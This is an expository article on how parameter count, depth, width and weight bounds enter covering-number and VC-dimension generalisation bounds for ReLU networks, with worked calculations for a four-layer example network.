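# How parameter count, depth and width enter generalisation bounds for neural networks with bounded weights

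## What a generalisation bound for a neural network says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained neural network can do on new data than on its training data. A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that the network will do well on new data, because a large enough network can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. Under the bound, the loss on new data is at most the training loss plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples increases and grows with the variety of functions the network could compute with other weights.

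When every weight must lie in a fixed interval, the variety of functions a network can represent depends on the number of weights, the number and width of the layers, and the size of the interval. How these quantities enter the bound matters when choosing a network for a fixed dataset. If the bound grows in step with the number of weights, the theory favours the smallest network that can represent the target tolerably well. If it depends mostly on how large the weights are, a much bigger network may also generalise well.

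A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, so a bound of 0.5 is compatible with a true gap of 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, warns that bounds of this type can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

### The class of networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix of weights, add a vector of biases) with a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. The usual nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Starting from an input z₀ = x with d coordinates, the network computes

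zₖ = ReLU(Aₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

for k = 1, 2, …, L − 1, and a last affine map without the ReLU turns the result into the output. The depth L is the number of affine maps. The width W is the largest number of units in any layer, and Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, count the inputs as a layer for this purpose. The weight bound B is the largest absolute value that any single weight or bias may take.

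For example, a network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units each, one output and all weights in [-1, 1] has L = 4, W = 64 and B = 1. Its parameter count P is as follows.

| Affine map | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs to 64 units | 640 | 64 | 704 |
| 64 units to 64 units | 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| 64 units to 64 units | 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| 64 units to 1 output | 64 | 1 | 65 |
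| Whole network | 8,896 | 193 | 9,089 |

The two square matrices between hidden layers hold most of the parameters, so P is of order W²L. Doubling the width to 128 raises P to 34,561, nearly four times as many, while doubling the number of hidden layers to six raises it to only 21,569.

The class of networks is the set of all functions that this architecture can compute with weights between −B and B. Different lists of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but leaves the function unchanged. Ou and Bölcskei therefore use separate names for the list of weights and the function it computes, and a generalisation bound concerns the function.

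### Training loss, expected loss and the gap

Suppose we draw n examples independently from one distribution, each an input paired with a label. A loss function measures the error of each prediction against its label, and is zero for a perfect prediction. The training loss Rₙ(f) of a network f is its average loss over the n examples. The expected loss R(f) is its average loss over the whole distribution, which we cannot compute because we do not know the distribution. The generalisation gap is R(f) − Rₙ(f).

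The excess risk of f is R(f) − R(f\*), where f\* is the best possible predictor of any form. If a network has training loss 0.05 and expected loss 0.12, and f\* has expected loss 0.04, then the generalisation gap is 0.07 and the excess risk is 0.08. Even f\* usually has some loss. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the example of predicting the quality of coffee from features such as price and origin. Two tasters may rate the same brand differently, and no predictor can match both.

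The same example shows how a bound can hold for every distribution, even a lopsided one. A buyer who never buys coffee under one euro has no data on cheap coffee, and a network trained on that buyer's notes may rate it very badly. But the buyer will hardly ever need those ratings, so the mistakes barely count towards the expected loss. The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so it no longer applies if the buyer's habits change. Petersen and Zech add that the independence of the examples is also often doubtful in practice.

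### Where the excess risk comes from

Three networks in the class matter here. Let g be the one with the lowest expected loss, h the one with the lowest training loss, and f the one that training actually returns. Write G for the largest difference between R and Rₙ, in either direction, over the whole class. Then

R(f) − R(f\*) = [R(g) − R(f\*)] + [R(f) − R(g)]

R(f) − R(g) = [R(f) − Rₙ(f) + Rₙ(h) − R(g)] + [Rₙ(f) − Rₙ(h)]

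R(f) − Rₙ(f) + Rₙ(h) − R(g) ≤ [R(f) − Rₙ(f)] + [Rₙ(g) − R(g)] ≤ 2G

The first two lines only add and subtract terms. The last line uses Rₙ(h) ≤ Rₙ(g), which holds because h has the lowest training loss.

R(g) − R(f\*) is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the search to this class, and more data cannot reduce it. Rₙ(f) − Rₙ(h) is the optimisation error, the difference between the final training loss and the lowest one possible in the class. Since losses are never negative, it is at most the final training loss, so a network that fits its data almost perfectly has almost no optimisation error. The remainder is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a network using a finite sample, and it is at most 2G. Any bound on the gap that holds for the whole class at once therefore also bounds the estimation error.

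In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added optimisation error to the earlier split into approximation error and estimation error. They define it through expected loss and show that it is comparable in size to the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. They added it to account for limited computing time, when it can be better to optimise roughly and process more examples. When examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can train until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves the original trade-off, in which a larger class has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. This trade-off applies when choosing a network size for a fixed dataset.

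### The bound for a finite list of functions

The simplest way to control G is to suppose that the class contains only K functions, all fixed before anyone looks at the data, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. For any one of these functions, the losses on the n examples are independent numbers in [0, 1] whose average is Rₙ(f) and whose expectation is R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits the chance that the two differ by more than t to at most

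2 exp(−2nt²).

The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound. Applied to all K functions, it gives a failure probability of at most 2K exp(−2nt²). Set that equal to a small number δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the list satisfies

|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

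where the logarithm is natural, as are the others below.

Hoeffding's inequality alone does not cover a trained network, because training picks the network after seeing the data and favours one whose error on the sample is low by chance. The union bound gives a guarantee that holds for all K functions at once, and therefore for whichever one training selects.

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, log(2K/δ) is log 40,000, about 10.6, and the gap is at most 0.023. A million functions would raise this limit only to 0.030. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, so a class can be very large before the bound becomes much looser.

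A class of networks whose weights can be any real number is infinite, but a computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so the class is finite in practice and the bound applies. At 32 bits per weight, the 9,089 parameters allow up to 2^290,848 settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 201,600. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a gap of at most 3.2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The count is crude because it treats two networks as different when one weight differs in its last bit, although their outputs may be almost the same.

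### Covering numbers for infinite classes

If the weights can be any real numbers in the interval, K is infinite and the bound above gives no information. For some infinite classes, no such bound can hold. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) contrasts two infinite classes on the number line. The first consists of the open subsets of [0, 1]. For any sample, some open set made of tiny intervals around the sampled points contains all of them and almost nothing else, so its frequency in the sample is 1 while its true probability under a uniform distribution is close to 0. The second class consists of the half-lines "all x up to a", one for each real number a. On r distinct points the half-lines can produce only r + 1 different splits, and their frequencies all converge to their probabilities together. Convergence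 depends on how many members of the class can be distinguished on a sample.

Covering numbers make this precise for functions with real-valued outputs. Measure the distance between two functions by the largest difference between their outputs over all allowed inputs. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. (Ou and Bölcskei require the chosen functions to belong to the class, while Petersen and Zech's definition lets them lie outside it. Switching between the conventions costs at most a factor of 2 in ε.)

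Covering the interval [0, 1] to within ε takes 1/(2ε) points, rounded up, because each point covers a stretch of length 2ε. For ε = 0.05 that makes ten points, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the metric entropy is log 10, about 2.3. Halving ε doubles the number of points but adds only log 2, about 0.7, to the entropy. In a cube with q coordinates, a grid needs that many points along each axis, so the number of points is raised to the power q and the entropy is multiplied by q. Parameter count enters the theory as this factor q, once a cover of the weights yields a cover of the networks.

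For example, take the class of constant predictions, which contains every number c from 0 to 1, with labels in the same range and loss |c − y|. This class is infinite, but 500 constants cover it to within ε = 0.001. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the finite bound gives those 500 a gap of at most 0.022. Moving from any other constant to the nearest of the 500 changes the expected loss and the training loss by at most 0.001 each, so every constant in the interval has a gap of at most about 0.024. A coarser cover would have fewer points but a larger rounding error.

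### Early history

Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. They replaced K with the largest number of ways in which a class can split a sample in two. The size of the largest sample that a class can split in every possible way later became known as its VC dimension. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied the method to networks of threshold units, whose outputs are only +1 or −1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they found that reaching an error rate a takes about P/a examples, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy, and remarked that this rule seemed to work fairly well in practice. For a threshold network with the shape of the 9,089-parameter example, the rule gives about 91,000 examples. Their theorem with its constants included requires 32 million, along with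 95% accuracy on the training set, and they called the leading constant "undoubtably an overestimate". Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, a 1996 conference paper that appeared in full in 1998, started from the observation that networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. He capped the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, rather than each weight separately, and proved a bound for smooth, bounded units that does not depend on the number of units, although the cap enters with an exponent that grows roughly as the square of the depth. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *The Dimensions of Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, set out both approaches for networks with small weights, giving one bound that grows with the number of parameters and another that grows with the size of the weights but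 does not depend on their number.

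## Turning bounded weights into a finite count of functions

Restricting each weight to values on a grid turns the infinite class of networks into a finite list. To show that this list is a cover, we need to limit how much the output can change when the weights change slightly, and bounded weights let us do this. An error in one weight may grow through the later layers, but only by a factor that we can calculate from the depth, the width and the weight bound. This factor determines how fine the grid must be, and the grid's fineness and the number of weights then determine the length of the list.

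Ou and Bölcskei make the argument for ReLU networks with one output, depth at most L, width at most W, and all weights and biases in [−B, B], where B is at least 1. The result for B = 1 also covers smaller intervals, since they lie inside [−1, 1]. Ou and Bölcskei assume that every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. They remark that the upper bound is "not conceptually new" and prove it in full to keep track of the constants.

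### How far a small change in the weights moves the output

Take two networks with the same architecture, and suppose that no weight or bias differs by more than h between them. Then, for every allowed input, their outputs differ by at most

L (W+1)^L B^(L−1) h.

Ou and Bölcskei take this lemma from *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024). The proof is by induction over the layers.

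The induction needs a limit on the size of the signals inside the network. Write |z| for the largest absolute value among the coordinates of z. A unit in layer k adds up at most W products, each of a weight no larger than B and a signal no larger than |zₖ₋₁|, and then adds a bias no larger than B. The result is at most WB|zₖ₋₁| + B, and the ReLU cannot make it larger. Since |z₀| ≤ 1, it follows that

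|zₖ| ≤ ((W+1)B)^k.

Now write zₖ and zₖ′ for the signals in the two networks after layer k, and Dₖ for the largest possible value of |zₖ − zₖ′|. Both networks receive the same input, so D₀ = 0. After that, the signals can differ because the incoming signals already differ or because the weights of the layer itself differ:

(Aₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ) − (Aₖ′zₖ₋₁′ + bₖ′) = Aₖ(zₖ₋₁ − zₖ₋₁′) + (Aₖ − Aₖ′)zₖ₋₁′ + (bₖ − bₖ′).

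The old difference contributes at most WB·Dₖ₋₁. The new differences in weights and biases contribute at most Wh|zₖ₋₁′| + h, which is no more than (W+1)h((W+1)B)^(k−1). The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so

Dₖ ≤ (W+1)B·Dₖ₋₁ + (W+1)^k B^(k−1) h.

Suppose Dₖ₋₁ is at most (k−1)(W+1)^(k−1) B^(k−2) h. Multiplying by (W+1)B gives (k−1)(W+1)^k B^(k−1) h, and the new error adds another (W+1)^k B^(k−1) h, so Dₖ is at most k(W+1)^k B^(k−1) h. Taking k = L gives the lemma.

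The factor L arises because every layer contributes the same amount, (W+1)^L B^(L−1) h, to the bound. An error in an early layer acts on small signals, but many later layers multiply it. An error in the last layer acts on signals that may already be very large, but no later layer multiplies it.

For the example network (10 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units, weights in [−1, 1]), the lemma gives 4 × 65⁴ × h, or about 71.4 million times h. Such growth can occur, for example when every weight is 1, every bias is 0 and every input is 1. The units in the three hidden layers then have the values 10, 640 and 40,960, and the output is 2,621,440. Lowering every weight by 0.001 lowers the output by about 10,470, while the lemma's bound on the change is about 71,400. Most of the discrepancy comes from the input layer, which has 10 coordinates, whereas the bound is calculated with 64.

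A trained network whose weights have mixed signs will usually amplify errors far less than this. In *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues bound the amplification using the norms of the weight matrices rather than the sizes of individual entries. Let r ≥ 1 bound the Euclidean norm of every weight matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) and the length of every bias vector. They prove that the function changes by at most a constant times W L² r^(L−1) h, and they give pairs of networks for which the change is nearly a constant times L r^(L−1) h. Exponential growth with depth is therefore unavoidable in the worst case whenever r exceeds 1, though the exponential factor disappears when r is 1. A W-by-W matrix with every entry equal to B has norm WB, and setting r to this value gives roughly the growth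 in the lemma.

### Rounding to a grid

The second step replaces each weight by a nearby multiple of 2^(−b), a number with b binary digits after the point. Ou and Bölcskei round towards zero. This moves a weight by at most 2^(−b) and never takes it outside [−B, B], so the rounded network still belongs to the class, as their definition of a cover requires. (Rounding to the nearest multiple would halve the error and save one bit per weight, but it could push a weight just past B when B is not itself on the grid.)

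By the lemma, rounding changes the output by at most L(W+1)^L B^(L−1) 2^(−b). To keep this below ε, it is enough to take

b = log₂( L(W+1)^L B^(L−1) / ε ), rounded up to a whole number.

The rounded networks then form an ε-cover of the class. Each network differs from some rounded network by at most ε on every input, so it also differs by at most ε on average over any distribution of inputs.

If the input coordinates can be as large as R instead of 1, all the signals in the proof can be R times larger, and b rises by about log₂ R. Feeding the example network raw pixel values from 0 to 255 would add eight bits to every weight. Rescaling the inputs avoids this but changes the class, because the same weight bound then allows only less steep functions of the original pixels.

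### Counting the rounded networks

If the grid has q points in [−B, B], a fixed architecture with P parameters has q^P possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is P log q. Different settings may give the same function, so q^P is an upper limit on the number of distinct functions.

Ou and Bölcskei's class also includes every smaller architecture. Ou and colleagues allow for this by noting that there are at most L·W^(L+1) ways to choose the depth and the layer widths, and that no choice has more than LW(W+1) parameters. The base-2 logarithm of the total is therefore at most

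log₂ L + (L+1) log₂ W + LW(W+1) log₂ q ≤ 5W²L log₂ q.

They also describe this count as the number of bits a computer needs to store the depth, the widths and each weight. The depth and widths take up very few of these bits. For depth up to 4 and width up to 64, L·W^(L+1) is 2³², so including all the smaller architectures adds at most 32 bits.

The number of grid points q is at most 2·2^b·B + 1. Ou and Bölcskei substitute the chosen b and simplify to get log₂ q ≤ 3 log₂( L(W+1)^L B^L / ε ). The power of B has risen from L − 1 to L because a longer interval contains more grid points. Since L ≤ (W+1)^L, removing the separate factor L from inside the logarithm at most doubles it. The constants 5, 3 and 2 multiply to 30, and the result is

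log N(ε) ≤ 30 W²L log( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ), for ε below 1/2.

The inequality holds in any base, provided both logarithms use the same one. For networks at least 60 wide and 60 deep, a lower bound of the same form also holds, with a smaller constant.

### How each quantity enters the count

The logarithm splits into a sum:

log( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ) = L log(W+1) + L log B + log(1/ε).

The factor in front, W²L, is the number of parameters up to a constant. The sum gives the precision needed for each parameter. At a fixed precision, doubling the number of parameters doubles the entropy.

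Depth increases the entropy in two ways. More layers mean more parameters, and each parameter needs more digits because there are more multiplications between an early weight and the output. Multiplying the number of parameters by the digits per parameter gives one term of order W²L² log((W+1)B) and another of order W²L log(1/ε). When ε is moderate and the network is deep, the first term dominates, and doubling the depth roughly quadruples the entropy. The second term dominates only when ε is smaller than ((W+1)B)^(−L), which is about 0.00000006 for the example network. Ordinary prediction does not need a cover that fine, so the extra digits required by depth matter in practice.

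Width has a large effect through W² and a small one through log(W+1). The weight bound B and the accuracy ε appear only inside logarithms, but log B is multiplied by L. Multiplying B by ten therefore adds L log 10 to the precision per parameter, while dividing ε by ten adds only log 10.

### The example network

At ε = 0.01, the general formula with the constant 30 gives about 15.1 million bits for the example network. Counting directly gives far fewer. Since log₂(71.4 million / 0.01) is about 32.7, each parameter needs b = 33 fractional bits. The interval [−1, 1] then contains 2³⁴ + 1 grid points, which is 34 bits per parameter if we ignore the extra point. The 9,089 parameters therefore take 309,026 bits, or about 214,000 nats, the natural-logarithm units used in the error bounds for finite lists.

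The direct count is about 49 times smaller than the formula's value. A factor of 9 comes from replacing the true number of parameters with 5W²L, which is 81,920 here. The remaining factor of about 5.4 comes from simplifying the logarithms generously. The formula is useful for its dependence on L, W, B and ε, but numerical statements about a particular network should start from the direct count.

Changing one feature of the network at a time, again at ε = 0.01, gives the following.

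| Network | Parameters | Fractional bits | Bits per parameter | Metric entropy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 9,089 | 33 | 34 | 309,000 bits |
| Width 128 | 34,561 | 37 | 38 | 1,313,000 bits |
| Depth 8 | 25,729 | 58 | 59 | 1,518,000 bits |
| Weights in [−10, 10] | 9,089 | 43 | 47.3 | 430,000 bits |

Doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by 3.8. It also nearly doubles the factor W + 1 in each of the four layers, which raises the precision by one bit per layer, from 34 bits to 38. The entropy therefore grows by a factor of about 4.2, nearly all of it due to the larger parameter count.

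Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 gives the network seven hidden layers instead of three and 2.8 times as many parameters. The amplification now contains 65⁸ instead of 65⁴, which adds 24 bits per parameter, and the factor L adds one more. Each parameter therefore needs 59 bits, and the entropy is 4.9 times that of the original network. The entropy is also larger than that of the network with doubled width, although the deeper network has a quarter fewer parameters.

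With weights in [−10, 10] the parameter count stays the same. The three factors of 10 in B^(L−1) add ten fractional bits after rounding up, and the interval is ten times as long, which adds another 3.3 bits. The total of 47.3 bits is the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is no longer close to a power of two. The entropy rises by 39%, which is modest for weights ten times as large, but the increase in bits would be much larger in a network with many more layers.

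The accuracy ε affects the count even less. Relaxing it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the count only to about 282,000 bits, and tightening it to 0.001 raises the count only to about 345,000. Of the 34 bits per parameter in the original example, about 26 offset the worst-case amplification, fewer than 7 come from the accuracy of 0.01, and the rest come from rounding up and from the length of the interval. If the matrix norms are capped at r = 1, the inequality of Gonon and colleagues leads to about 20 bits per parameter instead of 34.

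At ε = 0.01 the cover has more members than the crude count of 2^290,848 settings at 32 bits per weight, which it was meant to improve on. Its grid has to be fine enough for the network that amplifies errors most, and 32 bits per weight are too few for that network. The cover is still useful because it applies to weights that can be any real numbers and makes the roles of depth, width and weight size explicit.

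Removing duplicates would not help much either. The 64 units of a hidden layer can be reordered in 64! ways without changing the function, and the base-2 logarithm of 64! is about 296. Merging all the reorderings in three hidden layers therefore saves at most 888 bits out of 309,026.

### Sparse networks, quantised weights and smooth activations

An earlier form of the bound counts only the parameters that are not zero. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, considers networks with weights in [−1, 1] of which at most s are non-zero, in positions that may vary from one network to another. His L counts hidden layers. With L as the number of affine maps, his bound for a network with one output is

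log N(ε) ≤ (s+1) log( 2LV² / ε ),

where V is the product of (units + 1) over all the layers, including the input and the output. For the example network V is 11 × 65 × 65 × 65 × 2, about 6 million.

His proof changes the weights one layer at a time and adds up the changes in the output. Because it uses the actual width of each layer, it bounds the total change by L·V·h, which is about 24 million times h in the example and a third of the bound from the lemma with a single width W. V is squared because one factor comes from the amplification of errors, as before, and the other from the choice of which parameters are non-zero. There are at most V^s ways to place them.

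If only 1,000 of the example network's parameters are non-zero, this bound gives about 55,000 bits at ε = 0.01, compared with 309,000 for the full network. If all of them are non-zero, it gives about 497,000 bits, because it uses 22.5 bits per parameter to record positions that are already known. This way of counting gives a smaller bound only when sparsity is substantial.

Schmidt-Hieber also removes the hidden widths from the bound. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect and can be deleted. With at most s non-zero parameters, no hidden layer needs more than s units, so s can replace the hidden widths inside the logarithm. For s = 1,000, ten inputs and three hidden layers, this gives about 86,000 bits, even if every hidden layer has a million units. In this setting, the number of non-zero parameters replaces P, and the number of potential parameters can far exceed the sample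 size.

The same reasoning works for a sparse network with a general weight bound. Each non-zero parameter has at most P possible positions, and the perturbation lemma fixes the grid, which leads to

log N(ε) ≤ s log( 3PL(W+1)^L B^L / ε ).

The weight bound is raised to the power L, as it is for full networks. For the example with s = 1,000 and B = 1, the result is about 47,000 bits.

All of these savings depend on a training method that returns a network with few non-zero weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, call such sparsity constraints intractable. Like Ou and Bölcskei, they let any number of weights be non-zero and limit the size of each one. Their networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble the ReLU with its corner rounded off and are common in large language models.

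The induction changes little for smooth activation functions. It used only the facts that the ReLU does not increase the distance between two numbers or the size of a signal. GELU maps zero to zero and can stretch a distance by a factor of up to about 1.13, so the bound on the output change gains a factor of 1.13^(L−1). For the example network, this adds half a bit per parameter, or one bit after rounding up, and the entropy becomes about 318,000 bits. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the activation is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. This excludes SwiGLU, a gated activation that grows quadratically, though they expect the analysis to extend to it with minor changes.

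Their entropy bound for networks of depth 7 has the familiar shape. Let a be the accuracy with which the network has to approximate a target of smoothness β. They take a width of order a^(−d/(2β)), so that P is of order a^(−d/β), and a weight bound that is a power of 1/a. The entropy is then at most a constant times

a^(−d/β) ( log(1/ε) + log(1/a) ).

The first factor is the parameter count. The term log(1/a) stands for log W and log B together, and the constant includes the effect of depth because the depth is fixed at 7.

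The logarithm can still be large. For a target with ten inputs and smoothness 2, the construction allows weights up to the order of (1/a)^35. At an accuracy of a = 0.1 that is 10^35 up to a constant, and seven factors of this size inside the logarithm contribute more than 800 bits per parameter. Such weights do not worsen the rate of convergence, which depends only on how the logarithm grows, but they would make the bound for any actual sample very large.

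Networks whose weights take only a few values from the start are the other extreme. If each weight of the example network is one of 256 fixed numbers, the network has at most 72,712 bits of entropy at any ε, because the set of possible networks is already finite and no weights need rounding. Depth then enters only through the number of parameters, because its second appearance in the formula comes entirely from the precision that real-valued weights require.

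## Whether parameter count and depth must appear in the count

Rounding the weights to a grid produces a cover, but not necessarily the smallest one. A smaller cover might merge so many of the rounded networks that the parameter count or the depth no longer appears in the bound. Ruling this out requires showing that the class contains a very large number of functions that are far apart.

Ou and Bölcskei proved this for ReLU networks with weights in [−B, B]. If the width and the depth are both at least 60 and ε is below 1/2, then

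log N(ε) ≥ c W²L log( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ).

This is the expression from the upper bound, with a much smaller constant c in place of 30. Choosing a better cover of the whole class therefore cannot remove either the parameter count or the second appearance of depth inside the logarithm.

### Why no cover can be much smaller

Suppose the class contains M functions, every two of which are more than 2ε apart. No single function can lie within ε of two of them, because those two would then be within 2ε of each other. Every cover therefore needs at least M members.

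Ou and Bölcskei look for such functions among networks that use only one input coordinate, and they measure distance by the average difference between outputs over [0, 1]. Functions that are far apart on average are at least as far apart in their largest difference, so the lower bound holds for both distances. Requiring accuracy only on average over evenly spread inputs would not allow a much smaller cover.

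A continuous function that is straight on each of N equal pieces of the interval is determined by its heights at the division points, and each height can take any value between −E and E. Changing one height by δ affects only the neighbouring pieces, so it changes the function by about δ/N on average. For two functions to be ε apart, their heights at some division point must differ by roughly εN. This leaves about E/(εN) usable levels at each point, so the entropy is about N log(E/(εN)).

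Ou and colleagues had already shown that networks with weights in [−1, 1] contain all such functions with up to about W²L division points, as long as the heights are tiny. The number of independent heights is therefore of the same order as the number of parameters, which explains the factor W²L.

Depth enters the logarithm because layers can amplify a signal. The proof uses half of the layers to build the function and the other half to enlarge it. A layer can hold W/2 copies each of a signal's positive and negative parts, and the next layer can add up the copies with weight B, which multiplies the signal by BW/2. After L/2 layers, the heights are larger by a factor of (BW/2)^(L/2), so each one has exponentially more distinguishable levels. The logarithm of the number of levels is of order L log(WB) + log(1/ε). Multiplying this by the number of heights gives the lower bound.

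### What "tight" means here

The constant c is 1/(4·40²·120²), or 1/92,160,000, so the upper bound is about 2.8 billion times the lower one. For networks with 60 inputs, width 60, depth 60 and weights in [−1, 1], the bounds put the entropy at ε = 0.01 between 0.85 bits and 2.3 billion bits. Much of this gap comes from simplifying the formulas. The proof gives a lower bound of 800 bits before its last few steps, and counting the rounded networks directly gives an upper bound of 80 million bits, but these still differ by a factor of 100,000.

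Ou and Bölcskei call the bounds tight because the ratio between them stays below a fixed number, however large the network and however small ε. A formula with WL in place of W²L, or with one factor of L fewer, would fall below the lower bound for large enough networks. But the formula may still be far from the true entropy of any particular class. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants and the minimum size of 60 to keep the proof simple, and say both could be improved. As it stands, the lower bound does not apply to the example network, which has only four layers.

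### Limits on compression

The lower bound also limits how far one can shrink networks without changing what they compute. Suppose that every network in a class with width W, depth L and weight bound B has a network within ε of it in a second class, with W′, L′ and B′. An ε-cover of the second class then comes within 2ε of every network in the first. Its members may lie outside the first class, but moving them inside at most doubles the distance. The first class therefore has a 4ε-cover that is no larger than the ε-cover of the second, and it follows that

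c W²L log( (W+1)^L B^L / (4ε) ) ≤ 30 W′²L′ log( (W′+1)^L′ B′^L′ / ε ).

If W′²L′ is of smaller order than W²L, the logarithm on the right must be larger to compensate, which requires exponentially larger weights. For example, halving the width of networks with width 120, depth 60 and weights in [−1, 1] divides W²L by four, so the logarithm must be about four times as large. If both constants were 1, then at ε = 0.01 the narrower networks would need weights of up to about 4 million.

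With its constants included, the inequality holds for weights in [−1, 1], so it does not rule out this compression. Even when the second class must reproduce the first exactly, the result only rules out reducing W²L by a factor of more than 2.8 billion. The limit is useful for understanding how size requirements grow, and it applies to the network in the class that is hardest to compress. A particular trained network may be much easier to shrink by pruning its weights or training a smaller network to imitate it.

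A similar argument applies to weights with limited precision. Ou and Bölcskei show that networks whose weights take values from a finite set need at least a constant times log((W+1)^L B^L/ε) bits per weight to match every network of the same size with real-valued weights to within ε. This bound grows with depth, so deeper networks need more bits per weight even if one searches for the best combination of allowed values instead of rounding each weight separately.

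### Networks with unlimited weights

If the weights can be arbitrarily large, outputs can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite cover exists. But classification depends only on the sign of the output, so the VC dimension (the size of the largest sample that the function class can label in every possible way) can replace the metric entropy. The pseudodimension is a related quantity for real-valued outputs, defined by comparing each output with a threshold chosen for that point. For networks, it equals the VC dimension.

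Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of

PL log(P/L) and PL log P.

The two orders agree unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters. As with bounded weights, depth raises the complexity even when the number of parameters stays the same. However, the lower bound shows only that some network with the given P and L has a VC dimension this large, and others may have a smaller one.

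The lower bound comes from a construction called bit extraction, in which one weight stores many labels and successive layers read them out. The points to be labelled form a table with R rows and m columns. Each input consists of two lists, one for the point's row and one for its column, with a 1 in the matching position and 0 everywhere else. The first layer has one weight for each row, whose binary digits are the labels in that row. For a row with labels 1, 0 and 1, the weight is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625.

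The first unit outputs the weight for the chosen row, and the later layers recover its digits. Doubling 0.625 gives 1.25, so the first label is 1. Doubling the remainder, 0.25, gives 0.5, so the second label is 0. Doubling again gives 1, so the third label is 1. The column part of the input then determines which digit becomes the output. Changing only the R stored weights gives any other table of labels, so one architecture can produce every labelling of the Rm points.

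In 1998, Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir gave an earlier version of the construction, which reads one digit at a time and gives a VC dimension of order PL. Bartlett and colleagues later gained the logarithmic factor by reading r digits at once. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and use a group of units for each part to test whether the number lies in that part. This takes five layers and a little over 5 × 2^r units.

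Suppose 10,000 weights store 20 labels each. Reading one digit at a time takes 103 layers and 10,642 parameters, while reading four at a time takes 28 layers and 11,332 parameters. Either network can label 200,000 points in every possible way, which is about 18 points per parameter. But the construction needs very precise stored weights, with 20 binary digits each, and very large weights, of about 4 million, in the units that test the intervals.

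The number of labels that one weight can usefully store is also limited, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that a network can recover the last of m digits only if m is at most of order L log(P/L). As a whole number counts up from 0 to 2^m − 1, its last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1, so the output must rise and fall about 2^m times. The output of a ReLU network with one input has at most about (P/L)^L straight pieces, leaving out constants. Since at most P weights can store labels, bit extraction cannot improve the lower bound beyond order PL log(P/L).

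### Why parameters near the input count for more

The upper bound comes from fixing m inputs and letting the parameters vary. For each input, the parameters determine whether each first-layer unit is on or off. These conditions divide the parameter space into regions, and within a region the first layer's outputs are fixed polynomials in the parameters. Each later layer divides these regions further, as does the sign of the final output. If the network can give the m inputs every possible combination of labels, this process must produce at least 2^m sign patterns.

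A standard lemma limits the number of sign patterns of k polynomials of degree D in q variables to 2(2ekD/q)^q. The number of variables q matters most because it is the exponent. In a ReLU network, the signals that reach a layer depend on the parameters of all earlier layers, so those parameters count again as variables at that layer. Each parameter therefore counts once for its own layer and once for each later layer, so a first-layer parameter in a network of L layers counts L times.

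Bartlett and colleagues define the effective depth as the average of these counts over all parameters. It replaces L in their upper bound. For the shape of the example network, the sum is

4 × 704 + 3 × 4,160 + 2 × 4,160 + 1 × 65 = 23,681,

and dividing by 9,089 gives an effective depth of about 2.6. With all its constants, the upper bound allows a VC dimension of about 367,000 for this shape. The effective depth is close to 1 if nearly all the parameters are near the output. It is of order L if they are near the input or spread evenly, as in a network of constant width. The bit-extraction network also has most of its parameters near the input, where many later layers can process the stored digits.

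How strongly depth matters depends on the activation function. In the table, U is the number of units.

| Activation function | Lower bound on the largest VC dimension | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Step function (piecewise constant) | P log P | P log P |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | PL log(P/L) | PL log P |
| Piecewise polynomial of degree 2 or more | PL log(P/L) | PL² + PL log P, and also PU |

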